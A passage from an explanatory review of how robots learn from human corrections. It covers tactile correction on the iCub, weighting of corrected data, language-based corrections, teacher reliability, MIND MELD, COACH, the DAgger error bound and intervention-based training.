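In her postdoctoral work at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, Argall gave the teacher a more physical way to correct the robot. Argall, Sauser and Billard call the method Tactile Policy Correction in *Tactile Guidance for Policy Refinement and Reuse*. They used it on the iCub, a small humanoid robot, which had to position its hand to grasp an object.

The teacher demonstrates the reach by moving her own arm, which carries motion sensors, while the robot's arm copies it. From these recordings, the robot learns what position and orientation its hand should have at each moment. When the robot then performs the reach, the teacher can slide her fingers along touchpads on its forearm and hand to shift or rotate the hand. The robot responds at once and keeps the adjustment for the rest of the run, so if she shifts the hand 2 cm to the left, it stays 2 cm to the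 left of its planned path without further touch. Afterwards, the algorithm treats the whole corrected run as another demonstration.

Several demonstrations could easily drown out one corrected run, so the algorithm gives each recorded point a weight. With N demonstrated points and N_c corrected ones, the weights are:

demonstrated point: w = (1 − N/(N + N_c)) × (1 − w̄)

corrected point: w = (1 − N_c/(N + N_c)) × w̄

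Here w̄ is a number between 0 and 1 that the algorithm updates after each corrected run. Suppose there are 900 demonstrated points and 100 corrected ones, and w̄ is 0.5.

| | Points | Weight of each | Total weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrated | 900 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 45 |
| Corrected | 100 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 45 |

Each corrected point counts nine times as much as a demonstrated one, which exactly offsets the smaller number of corrected points. The weighting offsets the difference in number for any N and N_c, so w̄ is the corrections' share of the total weight.

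The corrections' share of the weight, w̄, changes over the course of the reach. At each moment, it is the fraction of corrected runs in which the teacher had already touched the robot. If there are two corrected runs and she first touched the robot 4 seconds into one and 6 seconds into the other, w̄ is 0 for the first 4 seconds, 0.5 for the next 2, and 1 after that. The robot therefore keeps the demonstrated motion until her earliest touch. But after 6 seconds the demonstrations have no weight, so a clumsy touch can replace several good demonstrations.

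Argall and colleagues gave the robot five demonstrations of grasping a ball, then corrected it by touch in three rounds. They tested each version from 15 random starting positions. The robot lifted the ball 13 times before any correction, and 15, 15 and 14 times after the three rounds. That difference could be luck, but the grip also improved, from an average of 1.7 fingers touching the ball to 2.7, where three make a stable grip. Touch made a much larger difference when the teacher used it to create a policy for a new task. The original policy never grasped the ball when it was in a different place, and it never grasped a bottle. New policies that the teacher built from it by touch succeeded at these tasks in 14 and 15 of 15 attempts.

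In *Tactile Guidance for Policy Adaptation*, Argall, Sauser and Billard (2010) compared correcting a robot by touch with giving it more demonstrations. The robot learned four grasping movements from four demonstrations each, and succeeded in 81.0% of the tests. Corrections by touch raised this to 92.9%, while four more demonstrations per movement lowered it to 75.0%, probably because the teacher gave them by remote control, which was imprecise. She had to control seven joints at once, so each demonstration added unintended variation. By touch, she could slide the robot's hand along a cylinder without changing anything else.

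Two thirds of the test positions were at the edges of the range of hand positions each policy allowed, so policies with a wider range were tested at more extreme positions. This exaggerates the drop in success but probably doesn't explain all of it. At random positions within the range, the robot's successes fell from 24 in 24 tests to 20 after the extra demonstrations, but stayed at 24 after correction by touch.

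This version also used a different weighting rule. It gave corrected points nearly all the weight where the demonstrations closely agreed, because Argall and colleagues took agreement as a sign that the task required precision. A corrected point counted no more than a demonstrated one where the demonstrations varied most, so a bad touch did less damage in parts of the reach that allowed many acceptable movements.

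### Corrections in words

Celemin, Maeda and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reinforcement learning of motor skills using Policy Search and human corrective advice* that correcting a robot by touch can be impractical or unsafe when the robot moves fast, as it would be with a moving Segway. For such cases they recommend simpler signals, such as those in A-OPI, which a teacher can give by keyboard, voice or gesture.

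A language model lets a teacher go beyond a fixed list of signals. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) presents ARCHITECT, in which a language model writes the program that controls the robot. After a failure, or at the end of an attempt, the system asks a person for a correction in ordinary language. The language model turns the answer into a short rule or a piece of code, stores it, and reads all the stored rules before it writes the next program. According to the paper, many existing methods use a correction once and then effectively discard it, so people have to repeat themselves.

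Compared with Tactile Policy Correction, ARCHITECT makes it easier to express a condition, such as slowing down only when the cup is full. A touch on the arm changes the motion but doesn't convey the reason for it. But words are worse for finely adjusting position. A teacher can rotate the iCub's hand until it looks right, but would struggle to say how many degrees that took. ARCHITECT's programs also rely on existing control and perception functions, so a correction can't produce a movement those functions don't support.

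People can also use written corrections alongside demonstrations. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants typed corrections to make a robot follow a preference, such as keeping away from electronics when carrying coffee. To test these corrections on a real robot arm, the researchers combined them with expert demonstrations, so participants could say what the robot should pay attention to while experts showed it how to move.

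### How far to trust each teacher

Even a teacher who can express any correction may choose the wrong one. In *Automatic weight learning for multiple data sources when learning from demonstration*, Argall, Browning and Veloso (2009) present Demonstration Weight Learning, an algorithm for robots with several teachers, some of whom may be better at the task than others. It treats each teacher as a separate data source and learns how much weight to give each source based on how reliable it proves.

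Demonstration Weight Learning draws on expert learning, a family of methods that shift weight toward advisers that have done well so far. In a simple version, every adviser starts with a weight of 1, and the algorithm halves that weight after each failure. If one teacher's data lead to one failure and another's lead to three, their weights become 1/2 and 1/8, so the better teacher has 80% of the total. Demonstration Weight Learning follows the same general principle but uses its own adaptive method.

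In a simulated task, Argall and colleagues found that the sources differed in reliability and that the learned weights improved the robot's performance. But a single weight for each source can't separate a teacher's good habits from her bad ones. If the best teacher always brakes late, the robot will weight her data heavily and learn to brake late too. With only one teacher, the algorithm can't shift weight to anyone else.

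The later Tactile Policy Correction algorithm does not learn how much weight to give each teacher's data. *Demonstration, Tactile Correction and Multiple Training Data Sources for Robot Motion Control* describes an iCub experiment in which one person demonstrated the task and another corrected the robot. The algorithm distinguished only between old and new data, and gave the new data more weight. It would have done so even if the second person had been the worse teacher. Argall, Sauser and Billard consider a reliability score for each source, but point out that the robot would need a way to evaluate it, such as a reward or a person's judgment. They left this problem for future work.

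### What people get wrong

People's corrections can be wrong in both size and timing. Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, in *MIND MELD* (2022), studied this with a simulated car that had to reach a large orange ball without hitting obstacles. Participants watched recorded drives and turned a steering wheel to show how the car should have steered. The researchers compared each person's steering with the best wheel position, which they had calculated for every moment. Some people turned the wheel too far and others not far enough, and some responded too early or too late.

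Schrum and colleagues used the responses of 76 people to train a neural network that learns a person's habits and adjusts their corrections to compensate. Another 42 people watched the recorded drives, so the network could learn their habits too, and then taught the car a new course by three methods. One was demonstrating the drive. In another, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the car drives, the person supplies the steering it should have used, and the car learns from those corrections unchanged. The third, MIND MELD, works like DAgger, but the network adjusts the corrections before the car learns from them.

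The adjustment improved the test participants' labels on the recorded drives by 37.6%. When they taught the new course, the car reached the ball 2.1 times as often with MIND MELD as with DAgger, and 2.6 times as often as with demonstrations alone. The same people used all three methods, in random order, so this is good evidence that faults in their labels had been making the car perform worse. MIND MELD's advantage over DAgger also tended to be larger for people who responded later. The correlation was 0.36, so lateness accounts for about 13% of the variation in how much MIND MELD helped people.

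The approach needs practice tasks with known right answers, and these would be harder to obtain for a robot folding clothes. It also assumes that each person's habits stay the same. The 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, in which people pushed a robot arm onto the right path, gives some reason to doubt this. When the arm moved directly toward its goal, participants stepped in after an average of 13.5 seconds with the good robot and 14.3 seconds with the poor one. By then, the good robot had 14% of its planned path left and the poor one only 5%. Different people supervised the two robots, so the study doesn't show anyone's habits changing. But a robot that learns successfully goes from poor to good, so its teacher may start to step in earlier.

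Argall's methods avoid some of these problems. In A-OPI, the teacher reviews a finished run, so her reaction time doesn't matter, though she may still select the wrong part of it. The advice-operator sets the size of each change, so she can't wildly overcorrect in one step. In Tactile Policy Correction, the robot paused while the teacher moved its hand, because the touchpads weren't always responsive enough. She could then see the corrected position before the robot continued.

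In COACH (Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans), the teacher corrects the robot while it is moving by signaling that an action should be larger or smaller. Celemin and colleagues describe COACH as based on the same kind of feedback as A-OPI. The algorithm estimates how large a change the teacher wants. It makes larger changes if she repeats the same signal and smaller ones if she alternates between the two. It also allows for the delay in her response.

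Celemin and colleagues combined COACH with reinforcement learning, so that a numerical score could limit the damage from occasional wrong advice. Depending on the task, the robot learned 4 to 40 times faster than by reinforcement learning alone. However, someone has to define the score, which is unnecessary when the teacher uses only corrections.

### Why corrections on the robot's own runs help

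Even a perfect correction helps little if the robot never encounters a similar situation again. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published the DAgger algorithm in 2011 in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, with a mathematical argument for why labels on the robot's own runs should help.

The argument starts with a robot that only copies demonstrations. Suppose it takes a wrong action with probability ε at each step while it is on the teacher's path, and that each wrong action costs 1. A mistake may take it somewhere the demonstrations don't cover, and in the worst case it then gets every remaining step wrong. In a task of T steps, a first mistake at step t can therefore cost up to T − t + 1. Multiplying by ε and adding up all the steps gives

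expected cost ≤ ε × T(T + 1)/2.

The limit on the expected number of wrong steps grows roughly with the square of T, the number of steps in the run. At 30 steps a second and one mistake per thousand steps, the robot can be expected to take up to 45 wrong steps in a ten-second run. In a twenty-second run the limit is 180, four times as many, even though the robot copies its teacher equally well at each step.

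DAgger tries to make the robot accurate in the places it actually reaches:

1. The robot learns a first policy from demonstrations.
2. It performs the task, and an expert labels each state it visits with the right action.
3. The algorithm adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy.
4. The robot performs the task again, and the process repeats.

The expert can share control during the runs, especially early on. According to a course exercise from TU Berlin, the expert controlled the first round in one of the original experiments and the learner controlled all the later ones.

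After enough rounds, the training data include the situations that follow the robot's own mistakes, so the robot can learn to recover. If its error rate is now ε wherever it goes, it makes about εT mistakes in T steps. If one mistake followed by the expert's actions adds at most u to the total cost, the expected cost is about u × ε × T. With u = 10 and the same error rate, the expected cost is 3 for the ten-second run and 6 for the twenty-second one, so doubling the length only doubles the cost.

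This result depends on several assumptions. The expert must give the right action in every state the robot reaches, including strange ones. The type of policy must be flexible enough to fit the pooled labels with few errors. Over many rounds, the training method must do nearly as well as the best single policy could have done on the same data. Mistakes must also be recoverable. If a Segway falls over, it fails every remaining step, so u can be as large as T and the total loss can again grow with the square of the task's length. The guarantee applies to the best policy from all the rounds, so one round of labels can still make the robot worse.

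The experiment by Schrum and colleagues shows how much the assumption about the expert can matter. DAgger's car, trained with ordinary people's labels, ended its drives on average about 12% closer to the ball than the car trained only on demonstrations. It ended about 28% closer when MIND MELD adjusted those labels.

A-OPI, which Argall and colleagues published three years before DAgger, also learns from the states the robot visits. But its operators compute each label from the robot's last action, so the label can change as the robot learns. In the earlier "turn less" example, the operator first supplied 40°/s, and then about 35°/s once the robot had learned to turn at 44°/s. If 40°/s is the right rate, a DAgger expert supplies 40°/s in every round, whatever the robot does. DAgger's guarantee therefore doesn't carry over directly, because it measures errors against an expert whose answer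 doesn't depend on the robot's last action. However, A-OPI requires less of the teacher, who only needs to know which way the turning rate should change.

### A robot that learns from human interventions

In many current systems, a person corrects the robot by taking over the controls rather than by labeling or editing its actions. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) describes methods in which the operator decides when to step in, and others in which the robot asks for help when a situation seems unfamiliar or risky. If the operator then brings the robot back to a familiar state before completing the task, the robot can learn to retry after a failure.

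In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used interventions to train a two-armed robot at the company Physical Intelligence. The robot's policy is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, 50 times a second. The policy first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. The researchers then trained it further on particular tasks, such as folding laundry and making espresso.

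In this later training, the robot attempts a task and a person records whether it succeeded. In some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control to prevent or repair a mistake. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, and the system uses its predictions to mark each action as positive or negative. The policy then trains on all the marked data, including the negative actions. When the robot next performs the task, the system gives the policy the positive mark as input to steer it toward positive actions. This resembles critique, except that a network does most of the marking.

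The method more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour on two of the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, and cut their failure rates by more than half. To succeed at the espresso task, the robot had to make a double espresso within 200 seconds without spilling the coffee or making another critical mistake. In a separate demonstration, it made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. The gains came from practice, success labels and interventions together, so they don't show how much the interventions contributed.

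The system marks every human intervention as positive, which Amin and colleagues call reasonable if experts always provide good corrections. But they report that taking over disrupts the run, and that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. In their view, interventions mainly fix large mistakes and help the robot find actions it would not have tried, but do little for subtler qualities such as overall speed. A-OPI's teacher can request more speed directly, while the robot in this system gets faster through practice, because the second network favors actions that finish the task in fewer steps.
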